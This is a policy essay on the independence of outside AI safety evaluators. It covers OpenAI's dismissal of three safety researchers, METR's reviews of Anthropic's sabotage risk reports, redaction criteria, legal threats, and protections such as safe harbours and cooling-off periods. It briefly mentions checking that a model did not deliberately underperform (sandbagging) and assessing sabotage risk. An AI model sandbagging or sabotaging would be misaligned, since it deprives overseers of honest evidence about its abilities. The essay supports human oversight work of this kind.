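People often move between AI companies and the organisations that assess them. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 are examples. Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Jasmine Wang had interned at OpenAI, led a team at the UK's AISI and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Mikita Balesni had helped found Apollo Research. Such moves spread expertise. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to criticise it, though nothing suggests that any of these three did.

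OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, the Wall Street Journal first reported (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The firings raise a problem for outside evaluators because they depend on employees who are willing to talk.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. It did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

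The researchers give a different account. Korbak, METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation during the work. Balesni had been discussing with other companies how to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang, whose case didn't involve outsiders, still had access to an executive's email that she had needed for recruiting. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

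Outsiders can't settle this dispute because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI may have had clear written rules while its staff followed looser ones during an unprecedented investigation.

The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Doing so would take little effort and would let the company enforce its rules without appearing to punish cooperation. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR. That hasn't happened, as OpenAI named METR as one of its partners in November.

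In its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions about its model, such as that Anthropic knew of no attempt by the model to perform badly on purpose. METR then arranged private interviews with employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers and also let METR contact other employees. METR had interviewed only one person when it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. Such interviews are one of the few ways an outsider can check what a company says about itself, but they work only if employees feel safe being honest.

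### Redaction and revision

METR first assessed a company's redactions in 2025, when Anthropic asked it to apply four criteria:

- *Scope*: what kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
- *Justification*: do the stated reasons hold up?
- *Balance*: does the public's interest in transparency outweigh the company's legitimate interests?
- *Materiality*: does the hidden text bear on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

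METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied these criteria to five redactions in the report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. Overall, it judged that disclosing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk.

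Checks like this can lead to small improvements. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some hidden information about differences between its models. Anthropic added a statement that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing power had effectively gone into the newer model. It didn't publish the estimate, but readers could see that METR's judgement rested partly on it.

The criteria cover only text that a company wrote and then removed. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published what it had told METR privately, so a company could avoid scrutiny by leaving something out of the report from the start. Also, only someone who has seen the original can apply the criteria, and in practice that is someone the company already trusts.

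A company can also revise its report after seeing an evaluator's criticisms. Anthropic did this in both sabotage reviews. METR's 2025 review originally contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version contained 9 minor and 3 significant ones. After Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report, METR removed six minor and two significant issues. Prompting such revisions is part of the purpose of a review, but someone who reads only the final version may think the company's first attempt was better than it was. METR now writes separate reviews of the original and revised reports. For automated research, it tells readers to use the original review.

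### Legal threats

Anthropic checked METR's reviews of the company before publication because the two had a mutual non-disclosure agreement. An evaluator who published despite the company's objection could face a claim for breach of contract. In the Opus 4.6 sabotage review, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training. METR says this didn't affect any major conclusion.

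Researchers with ordinary accounts may have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards, and the company could then suspend their accounts. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. Such promises are called *safe harbours*. A workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* also called for legal protection. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree not to retaliate against some evaluators who publish responsibly.

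A safe harbour would let people study questions that no company had invited them to study. But it would only protect their use of access they already have. Someone with an ordinary account could test a closed model's safeguards without fear of a lawsuit, but would still have no way to read its activations.

### Testing the other protections

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. A shared minimum could spare each evaluator from negotiating alone. Transluce used AEF-1 at OpenAI, which should help readers compare its working conditions with those of other evaluators. But minimum conditions protect independence only if evaluators refuse to work without them, and Apollo Research joined OpenAI's pilot even though the terms fell short of its own standards. AEF-1 would have more force if regulators gave less weight to evaluations that didn't meet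 it.

Meta-transparency, the right Apollo Research secured from OpenAI, lets an evaluator tell readers what the company withheld and how that limits the conclusions, even when the material stays secret. But an evaluator can report only the gaps it knows about, so a dataset that nobody mentions to it would go unreported. The evaluator also needs to be free to speak when a project fails. If a company could leave silently, as METR offered, readers wouldn't learn the most important limit, which is that the company had left.

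Disclosing conflicts is the easiest protection to adopt. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard template for auditors to report details such as their conflicts of interest, access and computing power, along with the audit's assumptions and limits. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), says evaluators should be explicit about which opportunities or risks they are testing for and where the results apply. Readers could then see which risks an evaluation left out. But disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, and readers still have to guess how much to discount the findings. METR's openness about its relationships has the same limitation.

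Some conflicts of interest need stronger rules. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. A *cooling-off period* would go further by making people wait before they move between a company and an organisation that assesses it. This would weaken the incentive to please a future employer. It would also make evaluators harder to find, because few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people have worked at the companies. A short ban on evaluating one's former employer, or on joining a company one has just evaluated, would leave most other moves open.

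Independent funding could protect researchers' choice of questions as well as their findings. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a common assessment fund that the Frontier Model Forum would help start. An evaluator paid by the fund would depend less on any one company. But the Forum belongs to the developers, and if they also controlled the grants, they could still avoid paying for research that none of them wanted. The fund would need independent trustees who could support researchers' own questions, much as eight foundations did for Social Science One. That project also showed that funding alone doesn't make a company hand over data.

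An appeal to a body outside management helps someone who has already found a problem or been refused, but not a researcher who never thought of applying. The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce's disputes would end up there too. An official with no ties to the company, such as the one who could rule on redactions under the FRONTIER Act, would be a stronger protection.

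| Protection | Helps an unwelcome finding reach the public? | Helps someone ask a neglected question? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum conditions such as AEF-1 | Yes, if evaluators refuse worse terms | Only if the conditions let evaluators set the scope |
| Meta-transparency | Partly, by revealing that something is missing | Partly, by showing what nobody could examine |
| Criteria for redactions | Yes, if an outsider has seen the original | No |
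| Disclosure of conflicts | Partly, by warning readers of bias | No |
| Cooling-off periods | Partly, by weakening the motive to hold back | Slightly |
| Independent funding | Yes, by reducing dependence on the company | Yes, if researchers propose the questions |
| Appeal outside management | Yes, if the body can overrule the company | Only after someone has applied |
| Safe harbour | Yes, for research it covers | Yes, but only with access the researcher already has |

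Most of these protections apply only after a company has given someone access. The protections in the table therefore help evaluators, who have reports to defend, more than independent researchers, whose main difficulty is getting a project started.

### The developers' reply

Developers can answer that if evaluators could publish everything they saw, companies would have to show them much less. Some secrets also protect the public, since a description of a safeguard's weak points could help someone get around it.

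METR's experience supports much of this. Under its confidentiality agreement, METR saw the full text of Anthropic's sabotage reports and drafts of Anthropic's internal reviews. It also got answers to more than two dozen questions about Opus 4.6. In 2025, one of its follow-up questions led Anthropic to investigate further, correct its original answer and revise parts of its report. METR could hardly have prompted these changes from the published version alone. It judged the redactions reasonable overall, so Anthropic doesn't appear to have used them to hide bad news in those reports.

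But this is an argument for removing specific passages and having an outsider check them, not for a right to block a whole report. Anthropic never used its veto on these reviews, so giving it up would have made no difference to the company in either case. METR wants future agreements to limit the company's review to redactions.

The trade-off between trust and independence is less strict than the developers' argument implies. METR says the companies in its spring exercise gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. In return, the companies could withdraw without METR disclosing it. A better arrangement would let a company withdraw but allow the evaluator to disclose the withdrawal, without revealing any secrets.

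An embedded team may also be able to study a wider range of questions without breaking confidentiality. It could reserve part of its time for experiments proposed by outside researchers. The company could object to the release of particular details but not to the topic, and the team could report any experiment the company refused to allow. This would give people with no contacts at the company some influence over what the team investigates, without requiring the company to trust them all.
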